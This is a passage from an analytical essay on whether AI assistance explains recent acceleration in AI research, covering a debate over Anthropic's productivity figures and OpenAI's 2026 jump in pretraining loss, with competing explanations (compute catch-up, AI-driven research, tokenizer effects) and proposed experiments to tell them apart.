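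Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He argues that if AI made each researcher more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more compute for experiments too. Counting that compute brings AI's share below half. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46, which is 46% of the increase. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments.

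Tadepalli's argument also implies that the factors depend on each other in a way the slowdown model leaves out. Better AI raises the return on compute, so companies buy more of it. A shortage of money or chips would then limit both experiments and some of the benefit of AI researchers.

Much of Anthropic's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear whether AI speeds up more complex work as much. Some research, though, may require little beyond such tasks. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's view that many past improvements in training data look like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error. Data accounted for the larger share of the gains in their study, so AI might speed up a good deal of progress without inventing anything new. But trial and error uses compute, so a company short of chips would benefit less.

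### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining figures that bear on all of these arguments. Companies train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and be a useful assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the company's pretraining log-perplexity, another name for the loss, and proposed that AI companies use it as a shared measure of progress.

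Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors, and Denain analysed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between about four and ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

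Steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern. In the fit from Gundlach and colleagues, each 10% cut in the avoidable part of the loss requires roughly tripling compute, so the loss should fall by a smaller amount each year. Something else must have changed in 2026, but the loss reflects the combined effects of compute, data and algorithms, so we can't tell from it which one changed.

More compute could explain much of the change. OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). That slow start is part of why the ratio of seven is so large. GPT-5 used only 2.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which is growth of about 1.5 times a year. If compute were the only cause and OpenAI had returned to the industry's fivefold yearly growth in compute,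 the loss would have fallen about four times as fast as before. This calculation is rough because better algorithms and data must also have lowered the loss in both periods.

A pseudonymous commenter makes a related argument in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*. After struggling for two years to scale up pretraining, OpenAI finished a model around March 2026 that Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply a backlog of ordinary human research using chips it already had. The commenter doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the default explanation that any theory about AI-driven research should have to beat.

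AI's help with research is the other main candidate. It fits the timing, and METR's findings at Anthropic make it plausible. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027. But the loss record doesn't show whether an AI or a human came up with the ideas.

Part of the change could also come from how loss is measured. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so splitting the same text into fewer, longer tokens changes the loss even if the model predicts equally well. The published numbers may not correct for this, although the switch came well before 2026 and would mostly affect the earlier slope. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

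Anthropic's data give a partial check. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept improving before then. The catch-up explanation predicts this difference, since Anthropic had less lost ground to recover. A small speedup at both companies could still have a common cause, such as AI assistance. The two companies used different test data, so the sizes of the two changes are not directly comparable.

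A faster fall in loss also hasn't produced a matching jump in ability. According to Techkoll, neither METR's index of AI capabilities nor Epoch AI's shows a break at that point. Researchers at METR suggest that models differ in how well they use long answers. Progress on that skill can raise test scores while the loss stays flat, and periods of progress on each can alternate. In Lorica's example from the earlier period, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A forecast of ability based on loss alone would have missed it, and a forecast that now extends the steeper loss trend could overestimate ability.

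The companies could narrow down the cause by training models with last year's algorithms on this year's compute, and with this year's algorithms on last year's compute, as in Davidson's example, and publishing the losses. That would separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Comparing the results with records of compute used in experiments would help show how much of the algorithmic part came from extra labour. If the catch-up explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly again in 2027, once OpenAI has used up its backlog, whereas AI-driven research should keep the slope steep or make it steeper.
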